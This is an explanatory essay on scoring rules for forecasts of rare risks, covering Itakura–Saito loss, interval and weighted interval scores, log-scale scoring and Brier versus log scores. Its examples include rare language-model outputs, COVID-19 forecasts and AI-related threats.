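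With few questions, there is a conflict between a stable score and one that rewards the number the decision needs. Asking the forecaster for both a median and a mean avoids most of this conflict. The scorer judges the median by absolute log error and the mean by Itakura–Saito loss. Gneiting similarly suggests that forecasting competitions that use several measures should let participants enter a different number for each.

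### A test on very rare model outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had to choose a loss for estimates of how often a language model produces a given output when that output is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. A company might care about such an output because the model will run far more often in deployment than in testing, or because attackers will look for the inputs that trigger it.

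"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The rare event was that a particular token (a word or piece of a word) was the model's top choice. Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind gave close approximations of the true probabilities. The tests used up to 256 tokens for each combination of model and kind of input, with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

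Wu and Hilton gave two reasons for choosing Itakura–Saito loss. It is a proper scoring rule, and it depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so the most probable tokens do not dominate the average. Their example is an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The squared error is about 10⁻²⁰, which makes the estimate look accurate, but the Itakura–Saito loss is 206.

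The best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled from those and reweighted the results. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail did worse. On the largest model, the best method had an average loss of 1.48, against 2.62 for the best single constant. Even the best method was not very accurate, since an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low would have a loss of 1.48.

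Wu and Hilton also repeated the scoring with squared log error, and the methods' average scores came out in the same order for all three models. This is less reassuring than it seems because of how they handled estimates of exactly zero. Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate, so a zero makes it infinite. To avoid this, they passed every method's raw estimates x through a formula, ax^c + b, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. The two losses differ in how they treat a tendency to guess too high or too low, but fitting the formula separately for each loss would remove much of any such tendency.

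Later work on the same benchmark suggests that this mattered. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the refitting needs the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real deployment. They scored the raw estimates instead and found that the ranking depended on the loss. Their new method beat an older extrapolation method on squared log error at all three model sizes, but the older method won on Itakura–Saito loss because it tended to overestimate. Which method is better therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

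Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses with a parameter that controls how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. One setting gives squared error and another gives Itakura–Saito loss. A setting between them gives the same penalty to estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor. To handle zeros, they add a small constant inside the formula. At the Itakura–Saito setting, this is the same as adding the constant to both the estimate and the truth. The loss then stays finite, and reporting the mean still minimizes the expected loss.

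The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on the constant, though. Parulekar and Liu used 3.3 in 10 trillion at this setting, which gives a zero a penalty of about 3,000 when the truth is 1 in a billion. Halving the constant would double that penalty. The rankings held when they varied the constant over four orders of magnitude, but a scorer should still fix it in advance. With human forecasters it is simpler to refuse zeros, since hardly anyone who writes "0" for the chance of a disaster means that it is impossible.

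All of these results come from tiny models and single tokens. Parulekar and Liu point to newer work that is closer to what a safety team wants to know, in which Angell and colleagues estimate how often repeated sampling from a model produces a whole harmful answer to a fixed question.

### When the measured truth is noisy or zero

The "true" value is usually a measurement too. If a token has a probability of 1 in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs would produce it only about four times, which Parulekar and Liu calculate gives a relative standard error of about 48%. They judge this small compared with the errors of the methods, but large enough to affect average scores for the rarest tokens. Measured rates of AI incidents will often have larger relative errors.

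Noise in test results can favour the wrong forecaster even if it averages out to zero. Suppose the true rate of some failure is 1 in 1,000, and a small test is equally likely to show 0.2 or 1.8 in 1,000. The average of the two results equals the true rate, but their geometric mean is 0.6 in 1,000. Over many such tests, a forecaster who said 0.6 in 1,000 would score better on squared log error than one who gave the true rate.

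Economists know this problem from forecasts of market volatility, which they can never observe directly. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derived the conditions under which a loss ranks forecasts correctly despite unbiased noise in the measurements. It is easy to check that Itakura–Saito loss does. The difference in loss between two estimates q₁ and q₂ is

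p × (1/q₁ − 1/q₂) + ln(q₁/q₂),

which is a straight line in p, so errors in p that average zero have no effect on the expected difference. Squared error passes the same test. But Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two losses with this property can still produce completely contradictory rankings, so robustness to noise doesn't settle which one to use.

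Noise can even make the measured rate zero. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and a company tests 100,000 conversations, it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so neither log error can be computed. Throwing out tests with no failures is a bad solution, because the measured rate in the remaining tests is 58% too high on average.

The scorer can repair Itakura–Saito loss by dropping −ln p, which is infinite when p is zero, along with the −1. Neither term involves the estimate, so the remaining penalty, p/q + ln q, ranks forecasters in the same order. It can be negative, but this does no harm. If every measurement is zero, however, whoever gave the lowest estimate wins, and the scorer learns very little.

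Fissler and colleagues also list the Poisson deviance among the penalties that reward reporting the mean and allow a true value of zero. Half the deviance is p × ln(p/q) + q − p, where p is the true value and q is the estimate. This is 6.7p for a tenfold overestimate and 1.4p for a tenfold underestimate, the reverse of Itakura–Saito loss. For a given ratio of estimate to truth, the penalty is proportional to p, so common events dominate the average again.

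Scorers who prefer log errors often add a constant to both the estimate and the true value before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Their rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size. For tiny probabilities, the constant has to be well below the smallest rate that matters. A constant of 1 would shrink the distance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 from two orders of magnitude to 0.0004 of one.

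### Probabilities close to 1

Ratio-based scores can make large errors look small when probabilities are close to 1. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attacks and a forecaster said 90%, the absolute log error is only 0.05 and the Itakura–Saito loss is 0.006, even though the forecaster expected 100 times as many attacks to get through as did.

For absolute log error, the usual fix is to replace the logarithm of p with the log-odds, log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). The two are almost the same for small probabilities. At 1 in 100, the logarithm is −2.00 and the log-odds are −1.996. They differ much more near 1, where the distance between 90% and 99.9% becomes 2.05 in log-odds. The best report is still the median. For Itakura–Saito loss, the scorer can use the probability of failure instead of success. The forecaster's mean for one is 1 minus the mean for the other, so the loss still rewards an honest mean, and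 the error in the example now gives a loss of 3.6.

The right version depends on how the risk model uses the number. If the model multiplies an attacker's chances of completing each step, changing one step from 90% to 99.9% raises the product by only 11%, so the plain ratio is the right measure. If the 99.9% is a safeguard's reliability, the model multiplies by the 0.1% chance that the safeguard fails, so the scorer should apply the ratio to that 0.1%.

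## Scoring intervals and quantiles, on the ordinary scale and the log scale

Narrow and Wide have the same median, so no rule for single numbers can separate them by their medians. We need a rule for intervals to tell them apart. Each end of an interval is a quantile, so we can start with a rule for a single quantile.

### From one quantile to an interval

The pinball loss appeared earlier as the loss of a regulator who minds underestimates more than overestimates. It also works as a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster reports q as their quantile at level τ, where τ is 0.95 for the 95% quantile, and the truth turns out to be y. The penalty is

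τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

The commuter from the first section gave 60 minutes as the 95% quantile for the trip to work. The penalty is 0.95 × 20 = 19 points if the trip takes 80 minutes, and 0.05 × 20 = 1 point if it takes 40 minutes.

The penalty for an underestimate is thus τ/(1 − τ) times the penalty for an overestimate of the same size. Substituting this ratio for c in the regulator's formula, F(q) = c/(1 + c), gives F(q) = τ. The forecaster therefore minimizes their expected penalty by reporting their honest quantile at level τ, whatever the shape of their beliefs.

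For a 90% interval from l to u, add the pinball loss of l at the 5% level to that of u at the 95% level. If the truth is inside the interval, the sum is 0.05 × (y − l) + 0.05 × (u − y), which is 0.05 times the width. If the truth is outside by some distance, the sum is 0.05 times the width plus that distance. Multiplying by 20 gives the interval score:

width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside it.

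*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general version. For an interval meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the multiplier is 2/α, which is 4 for a 50% interval, 10 for 80% and 100 for 98%.

The commuter's 90% interval of 25 to 60 minutes gets a penalty of 35 points if the trip falls inside it and 35 + 20 × 10 = 235 points if the trip takes 70 minutes. Raising the top by a minute always adds one point, but it removes 20 points if the trip takes longer than the new top. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such a trip is above 1 in 20.

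This penalises the trickster who guessed the heights of buildings by answering "between zero and a billion metres" nine times out of ten. Their average score would be about 900 million points.

Coverage and width together are not enough to rank forecasters, because neither measures how large the misses are. Allen and colleagues compared eight methods for predicting how many comments Facebook posts would get. One neural network's 90% intervals had 90% coverage and an average width of 1.11 in the study's units, while another's had 89% coverage and an average width of 1.57. The first network did better on both measures but had a worse average interval score, 6.17 against 4.34. Subtracting the widths leaves penalties for misses of 5.06 and 2.77, so the first network's misses were about twice as large on average.

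### More quantiles

The interval score does not depend on where in the interval the truth falls. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, which describes the design of an app for practising forecasts, Greenberg (2018) considers this unintuitive, because most people would say a forecaster whose interval is centred on the truth did better than one whose interval barely contains it.

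Asking for more quantiles fixes most of this. The weighted interval score, as set out by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, uses the median m and K intervals at different levels:

[½ × abs(y − m) + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] / (K + ½),

where IS₁ is the interval score of the first interval, and so on. Each weight of α/2 cancels the multiplier of 2/α, so the whole thing is just twice the average pinball loss of all the quantiles. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams during the pandemic, asked for the median and 11 intervals for deaths, from a 10% interval up to a 98% one. That comes to 23 quantiles.

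With ever more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. This score compares two curves. One is F(x), the probability the forecaster gives to values up to x. The other is the curve of someone who knew the answer, which is 0 below the truth and jumps to 1 at the truth. The CRPS is the total squared gap between them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

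If the forecaster puts all their probability on a single number, the CRPS is the distance from that number to the true value. The CRPS therefore extends absolute error to whole distributions and keeps the same units.

### Why a few quantiles don't give a log score

Statisticians often score whole distributions with another rule, the log score. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the log score is minus the logarithm of the density (the height of the forecaster's probability curve) at the true value.

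The log score depends on the density at the true value, which three quantiles do not determine. Narrow's quantiles put 5% of the probability above 1 in 10,000 but do not specify how it is spread. Suppose the true value is 3 in 1,000 and density is measured per order of magnitude. The log score is 8.7 if Narrow's beliefs form a bell curve on the log scale, and 4.4 if Narrow spreads the 5% evenly over the four orders of magnitude between 1 in 10,000 and 1. The interval score is 31.5 in both cases, because it uses only the true value and the quantiles Narrow reported.

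Bracher and colleagues think an analyst could probably find a workable way to fill in the curve between quantiles, but they see no easily justified way to draw the tails beyond the outermost ones. The tails matter because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster covering more than 50 US states and territories would see about one outcome a week fall outside their 98% intervals, and such misses strongly affect an average log score.

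The choice of scoring rule can determine which forecast scores better. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first gets the better log score, 9.37 to 9.69 (lower is better on both rules), because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 87.8 to 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the count were of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first.

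This tolerance can hide poor forecasts of extreme values. Two of the 26 models in a US influenza forecasting challenge had fairly accurate central estimates but gave far too little probability to extreme values. Their log scores were exceptionally poor, but their interval scores were comparatively good. Someone who worries mainly about extreme values should not take a good interval score as evidence that a forecaster has estimated the tails well.

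### Scores at different levels are not comparable

Nane and Cooke object that the interval score trades calibration for sharpness in a counterintuitive way. Suppose a forecaster knows that a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The honest 90% interval, 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95, where lower is better. The honest 80% interval, 0.1 to 0.9, has a better expected score of 0.90, and a 2% interval from 0.49 to 0.51 has a better one still, 0.51. Even claiming a 40% chance that the value is exactly 0.5 has an expected score of 0.83, which is better than that of the honest 80% or 90% interval.

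The arithmetic is correct. On this quantity, an honest interval at level 1 − α has an expected score of 1 − α/2, so the score always improves as the level falls. But the interval score is proper only at a fixed level. If the scorer asks for a 90% interval and the forecaster submits the 80% interval, 0.1 to 0.9, the multiplier is 20 instead of 10 and the expected score is 1.00, worse than the honest 0.95. The interval from 0.49 to 0.51 would score 4.8 on average. Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, concedes this for the single point, whose expected score rises to 5 when the scorer requires a 90% interval.

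The difference between the expected scores, 0.95 for the 90% interval and 0.90 for the 80% interval, is also meaningless, because the scorer can multiply all scores at one level by any positive number without changing what forecasters at that level should report. The weights in the weighted interval score reverse the order, giving 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048 for the 90% interval and 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the 80% interval. The scorer must therefore choose the level, and must never rank one person's 80% intervals against another's 90% intervals.

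Another of Nane and Cooke's examples is an interval from 0 to 0.9. It has the same width and the same 90% chance of containing the truth as the central one, but an expected score of 1.00 instead of 0.95. I would count this in the score's favour, except that the report asks its forecasters for two specific quantiles, and 0.9 is not the 95% quantile.

 Anyone who does want a lopsided interval can use a version that Allen and colleagues give, with a separate multiplier for each end.

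Nane and Cooke object more strongly to the units. A CRPS in metres becomes a different number in centimetres, so scores for quantities on different scales cannot sensibly be averaged. They instead score the quantile at which the true value falls in the expert's own distribution. This score doesn't depend on units, but they point out that the best possible score goes to an expert whose medians are always exactly right, however wide the intervals are. For quantities that are always positive, using logarithms removes the dependence on units and still penalizes wide intervals.

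### Taking logarithms first

On the ordinary scale, the lower end of an interval for a rare risk hardly matters. Narrow's lower end is 1 in a million. The worst possible miss on that side, a true frequency of zero, adds only 20 × 0.000001, or 2 in 100,000, to a width of 9.9 in 100,000. Garrabrant's *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* (2018) recommends measuring both the width and the miss in logarithms for this reason. In base 10, the interval score becomes

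orders of magnitude the interval spans + 20 × orders of magnitude by which it misses.

The score stays proper on the log scale because taking logarithms preserves quantiles. If Wide is 95% sure that a frequency is below 1 in 1,000, Wide is also 95% sure that its base-10 logarithm is below −3. Allen and colleagues note that the same holds for any increasing function, as long as the scorer applies it to both ends of the interval and to the outcome. Taking logarithms does not preserve means, which is why the insurance model in the previous section went wrong when its builders fitted it to logarithms.

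Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of a score, rather than of the forecast and outcome before scoring, makes the score improper. In their simulation, the true spread was 1 on the log scale, but the forecaster who reported 0.9 got the best expected score. Dividing the forecast and the outcome by the outcome can also make a score improper, for the same reason that percentage error rewards low estimates. Dividing them by the last value known before the forecast doesn't cause this problem.

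Greenberg writes the same log rule as a starting number of points minus one-twentieth of the penalty above. The rule does not depend on units, so Narrow and Wide would get the same scores whether they stated their frequencies per year or per decade. Greenberg recommends it for positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States, and the ordinary scale for quantities of similar size, such as years in the twentieth century.

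### Narrow and Wide on both scales

The next table gives the interval scores for three possible true frequencies. The scores on the ordinary scale are in units of 1 in 100,000.

| True yearly frequency | Narrow, log scale | Wide, log scale | Narrow, ordinary scale | Wide, ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 11.5 | 4 | 410 | 100 |
| 3 in 10 million | 12.5 | 4 | 11.3 | 100 |

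If the truth is 3 in 10,000, it is three times the top of Narrow's interval, or 0.477 orders of magnitude above it, and Narrow's score on the log scale is 2 + 20 × 0.477 = 11.5. If the truth is 3 in 10 million, the bottom of Narrow's interval is 3.3 times the truth, or 0.523 orders of magnitude above it, and the log-scale score is 2 + 20 × 0.523 = 12.5. On the ordinary scale, the second miss adds only 1.4 to Narrow's score, and Narrow beats Wide by a factor of nine even though Narrow's interval does not contain the truth.

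On the log scale, the two extra orders of magnitude in Wide's interval add two points to its penalty. A miss of 0.1 orders of magnitude carries the same penalty, so Wide scores better than Narrow if the truth is more than 26% above the top of Narrow's interval or more than 21% below the bottom.

Before the truth is known, each forecaster expects to get the lower (better) score. If the truth comes from a bell curve like Wide's, the expected scores on the log scale are 5.0 for Wide and 7.6 for Narrow. If the truth comes from a bell curve like Narrow's, the expected scores are 2.5 for Narrow and 4.0 for Wide.

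A single question is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, though. Even if Wide's beliefs are right, Narrow gets the better score on 63% of questions. On the log scale, it would take about 30 independent questions like this one for Wide's average lead to reach twice its standard error. On the ordinary scale it would take about 160, because a few very high frequencies dominate the average.

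Scores that include more of the forecast separate Narrow and Wide less sharply, because the two forecasts share a median. On the log scale, when the true value is 3 in 10,000, the weighted interval score with just the median and the 90% interval is 0.88 for Narrow and 0.63 for Wide, and the CRPS of their whole bell curves is 1.14 for Narrow and 0.92 for Wide.

### What changed in the European COVID-19 forecasts

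Bosse and colleagues give three arguments for scoring on the log scale. They make them for the CRPS, which the weighted interval score approximates.

One effect of using the log scale is that the score measures relative error. The previous section covered this for single numbers, and the CRPS on the log scale extends it to distributions.

Another argument for the log scale applies to anything that grows exponentially. If a quantity starts at a known value and grows at an average rate r for a time t, it is multiplied by e^(rt), so the error in the natural logarithm of a forecast is t times the error in the growth rate. If a forecaster misjudges the weekly growth rate by 0.1 over four weeks, the log error is 0.4 whether the guess was too low or too high. On the ordinary scale, the low guess is penalized only two-thirds as much as the high one, which favors forecasters who underestimate growth.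 The same would apply to forecasts of AI-enabled fraud if losses were growing exponentially.

The remaining argument for the log scale is that it can keep large countries from dominating the average score. On the ordinary scale, a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome. Where the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, large countries have larger expected scores, and taking logarithms makes the expected score about the same for every country. If the variance grows in proportion to the mean instead, as with simple counts of independent events, square roots equalize expected scores better.

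Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries over 92 weeks. On the ordinary scale, when the number of cases predicted two weeks ahead was ten times as high, the score was about 7.5 times as high. On the log scale, scores hardly varied with the number of cases, though they were slightly higher where numbers were small.

The models' rankings on a single forecast were mostly the same on both scales, but their rankings by average score changed considerably. The log scale penalized models more for failing to predict the start of a new wave and less for predicting continued growth after a peak. One model that tended to overshoot ranked higher on the log scale. A simple baseline model did worse there because its intervals often reached down to zero, which makes them extremely wide in relative terms. The combined forecast of all the teams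 came first on both scales.

The paper excludes about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a very few wildly wrong forecasts that would have dominated the averages. The results therefore show how the scale affects fairly well-behaved forecasts, and forecasts in a real contest would be messier.

Bracher and colleagues defend the ordinary scale. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should bring a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. This is hard to dispute for a health service allocating beds, and it is also right for an insurer predicting next year's total losses from AI-enabled crime. But someone testing whether an expert can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million learns almost nothing from scores that depend mainly on the most common events. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting both scales, and suggest users could also combine them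 in a weighted sum.

### Hard questions still count for more

Scoring on the log scale removes the effect of a quantity's size, but not the effect of the forecaster's uncertainty about it. If a forecaster's beliefs form a bell curve on the log scale, wrongly halving an honest 90% interval that spans one order of magnitude raises their expected score, where lower is better, by about 0.65. The same mistake on a question where the interval spans six orders of magnitude raises it by 3.9, so an average over the two questions depends mostly on the second.

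Bolin and Wallin (2019) formalise this problem in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. Suppose the true distribution has standard deviation s, and a forecast's centre and spread are both slightly wrong, by fixed fractions of s. A scoring rule is locally scale invariant if the expected penalty for these small errors does not depend on s. The log score has this property. The penalty is proportional to s for the CRPS and absolute error, and to s² for squared error.

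Bolin and Wallin also propose a scaled version of the CRPS that has the property. Written as a penalty, it is

E[abs(X − y)] / E[abs(X − X′)] + ½ × ln E[abs(X − X′)],

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term divides the typical distance from the truth by the distance the forecaster expected between two draws, so a large error costs less if the forecaster was openly unsure. The second term charges for that uncertainty, which stops people from escaping the penalty by giving very wide distributions. Bosse and colleagues point out that the result lacks the CRPS's simple interpretation as a distance.

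Bolin and Wallin acknowledge that scorers don't always want equal weight. If the forecasts are of disease cases by county, equal weight gives each person in a small county more influence than each person in a large one. A scorer who would rather keep the plain log interval score can group the questions by difficulty before seeing any forecasts, and report an average for each group. Bracher and colleagues give similar advice about forecasts for different dates, because those furthest ahead can otherwise dominate the average.

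### Zeros and small constants

Zeros cause problems for intervals on the log scale, as they do for single numbers. A forecaster who gives zero as the lower end of an interval gets an infinite penalty for its width. If the measured frequency is zero, every interval that starts above zero misses it by an infinite distance. Riley, in a comment on Garrabrant's post, says the log rule is too sensitive even for values close to zero.

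As with single numbers, the fix is to add a small constant a to both ends of the interval and to the outcome. The score stays proper if the scorer fixes a in advance. But a very small constant gives great weight to the smallest values, and a very large one has nearly the same effect as scoring on the ordinary scale. When Bosse and colleagues tried a constant of 0.001 on the European data, the smallest countries had the most weight.

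For rare risks, the constant can decide the winner. Suppose the measured frequency is zero.

| Constant a | Narrow's score | Wide's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 in a million | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 100 million | 42 | 25 |

With a constant of 1 in 100,000, the score is almost the same for zero and 1 in a million, so Narrow's miss adds little penalty and its shorter interval gives it the better score. With a smaller constant, Wide scores better, by a margin that depends on the constant chosen.

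A sensible constant is about the lowest frequency that the test could detect, since the test can't distinguish between values below that. Often it is better to ask how many dangerous answers a chatbot will give in a test of 100,000 conversations than to ask for the rate. Zero is then an ordinary outcome, forecasters can allow for chance in the test, and a constant of 1 means one conversation.

### Scoring the upper end separately

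On the log scale, a truth ten times higher than the top of an interval adds the same 20-point penalty as a truth ten times lower than the bottom. Narrow's score was slightly worse when the truth was 3 in 10 million than when it was 3 in 10,000. A regulator would consider the 3 in 10,000 miss worse, because the disaster was then three times as frequent as the top of Narrow's interval, whereas 3 in 10 million was below the bottom of the interval.

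Since the interval score is the sum of two pinball losses, a safety regulator can look at just the loss for the 95% quantile. This table shows that loss on the log scale, still multiplied by 20.

| True yearly frequency | Narrow, upper end only | Wide, upper end only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 in 10 million | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Narrow now loses only when the truth is above the top of Narrow's interval. The regulator could also keep both parts and count the upper one twice. Each part is proper on its own, so the double weight changes the ranking of forecasters without changing what any of them should report. Nobody has a reason to inflate their upper limit. If Wide raised its upper limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 to look cautious, Wide's expected score for the upper end would get worse by about half a point.

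## Scoring yes-or-no forecasts of rare events

Many risk questions are about whether something will happen, such as whether an AI-enabled attack will black out a city next year. The forecaster answers with a probability q instead of an interval. The Brier score is the squared penalty from the rain example, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Both scores are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. But the two scores penalize wrong forecasts differently, and the difference is large for rare events.

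### What each score charges for an error

Suppose the true probability is p. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Even a perfect forecaster's expected score includes the first term. The second term is the extra penalty for error. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the forecaster says 1 in 10,000, the extra penalty is 0.0009², which is less than a millionth. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.000999, so this tenfold underestimate makes the expected score only 0.08% worse.

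A low Brier score does not indicate skill when events are rare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes this point about both rare and very common events. Someone who answers 0 to every question about a 1 in 1,000 risk has an expected score of 0.001, much better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by correctly giving each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance.

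For the log score, the excess is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

When p and q are both small, the second term is very nearly q − p. If the forecast is k times the truth, so that q = kp, the excess is then about

p(k − 1 − ln k).

This is half the Poisson deviance from the section on single numbers, so the penalty is again 1.4p for a tenfold underestimate and 6.7p for a tenfold overestimate. The next table gives exact figures, in millionths of a point, for a true probability of 1 in 1,000.

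| Forecast | Brier excess | Log excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Infinite |
| 1 in a million | 1.0 | 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 400 | 2.3 | 580 |
| 1 in 100 | 81 | 6,700 |

When the true probability of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate more, on average, than a tenfold underestimate. If the disaster happens, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 loses 9.2 points and a forecast of 1 in 100 loses only 4.6. But the forecast of 1 in 100 loses slightly more in each of the 999 trials in 1,000 when nothing happens, and on average these small losses outweigh its advantage when the disaster happens. For very small probabilities, an underestimate has to be too low by a factor of about 2,200 before its average penalty matches that of a tenfold overestimate, and at exactly 1 in 1,000 the factor is about 2,300. The common claim that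 the log score punishes underestimates of risk more than overestimates is true on average only for errors more extreme than that, such as a forecast of 0.

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a matching result for counts of independent events, where the log score penalizes overestimating the rate more than underestimating it by the same factor. The direction of the asymmetry depends on the kind of quantity. If forecasters give an exponential distribution for the size of a loss, for example, the log score penalizes underestimating its scale more.

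*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a score designed for events like earthquakes. For a forecast q of an event with probability p, the penalty is q if nothing happens and q − ln q if the event occurs. The expected excess over the penalty for forecasting p is exactly p(k − 1 − ln k), where k = q/p. In MacKay's example, the right forecast is usually below 1 in a million. A forecaster who says 1 in 10 instead forfeits almost a tenth of their pay every time nothing happens, but loses the logarithm of ten rather than the logarithm of a million if an earthquake comes.

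### Which errors should cost more

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score altogether. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson considers the first a failure and the second a reasonably good attempt at estimating a very small probability. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, give the general rule that for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of 0 scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

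Which score is better depends on how people use forecasts. Suppose a user can pay c to prevent a loss of 1, and does so whenever the forecast q is higher than c. If the true probability is p, a wrong forecast misleads this user only when c lies between q and p, and the mistake then costs the difference between p and c on average. If many users have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss from the wrong forecast is (q − p)²/2, half the Brier excess. Suppose instead that their costs are spread evenly on the log-odds scale, so that as many users have costs between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Their total loss is then proportional to the log score's excess.

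The Brier score is sensible when decisions depend on probabilities anywhere from 0% to 100%, because hardly any of those decisions then depend on whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Jewson is right to reject the score for safety decisions, where the thresholds may be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but goes too far in calling for it to be abandoned everywhere.

The same reasoning explains why overestimates do more harm. A user misled by an underestimate fails to prevent an expected loss of p, so the mistake can't do more than p in expected harm. A user misled by a tenfold overestimate may spend up to 10p to prevent that same loss.

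Serafini and colleagues recommend the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence may put lives at risk. They show that it ranks a forecast four times too high ahead of one 1,000 times too low, while the Brier score ranks them the other way round. This is good advice for guarding against forecasts of practically zero, but the log score doesn't always favor the higher forecast. In the table above, a forecast 1,000 times too low gets a better log score than one ten times too high. A regulator who wants extra protection against underestimates has to ask for an upper quantile or set a lower threshold for action.

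The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most when a scorer averages rare and common events together. Suppose a forecaster says 55% for an event whose true probability is 50%. The expected penalty for that error equals the penalty for about 3,100 tenfold underestimates of a 1 in 1,000 risk under the Brier score, but only 3.6 under the log score.

Designers are tempted to put a floor under the log score because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 if the event happens. *AlphaBet* (2026), which is about training language models to forecast events, shows that the log score is no longer proper if the probability given to the actual outcome counts as at least 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 would lose 6.9 points if the event happened, whether they reported 1 in 10,000 or 0, but would lose slightly less by reporting 0 if it didn't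 happen. Anyone whose belief is below about 2.7 in 1,000 has a better expected score if they report 0 than if they report their belief. The scorer could instead treat every forecast below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000, whether or not the event happens. This removes the incentive to lie but erases the differences between very low forecasts. The Brier score needs no floor because its penalties are always finite.

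### How many trials it takes

Expected penalties are averages over a long run of forecasts, which may never happen. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a shorter record favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the record under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second. The natural logarithm of this ratio equals the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores.

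If one forecast gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and the first is correct, the natural log of the likelihood ratio favoring the first grows by 0.0014 per trial on average. At that rate, it takes about 2,100 independent trials to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the second forecast is correct, reaching the same odds in its favor takes about 4,500.

Even then the evidence may be disappointing. With a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of events in 2,100 trials is only about two:

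| Events in 2,100 trials | Chance | What the record says |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | Nearly 7 to 1 for the wrong forecast |
| 1 | 26% | 1.5 to 1 for the right one |
| 2 | 27% | 15 to 1 for the right one |
| 3 or more | 35% | At least 150 to 1 for the right one |

The odds therefore reach 20 to 1 only about a third of the time. The chance of reaching 20 to 1 stays above 90% from about 8,000 trials onward.

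The test used earlier for intervals requires an average lead of twice its standard error. Meeting it takes about 11,000 trials with the log score and about 20,000 with the Brier score. Multiplying all the Brier scores by a million would not change the number of trials needed, because the lead and its standard error would grow by the same factor.

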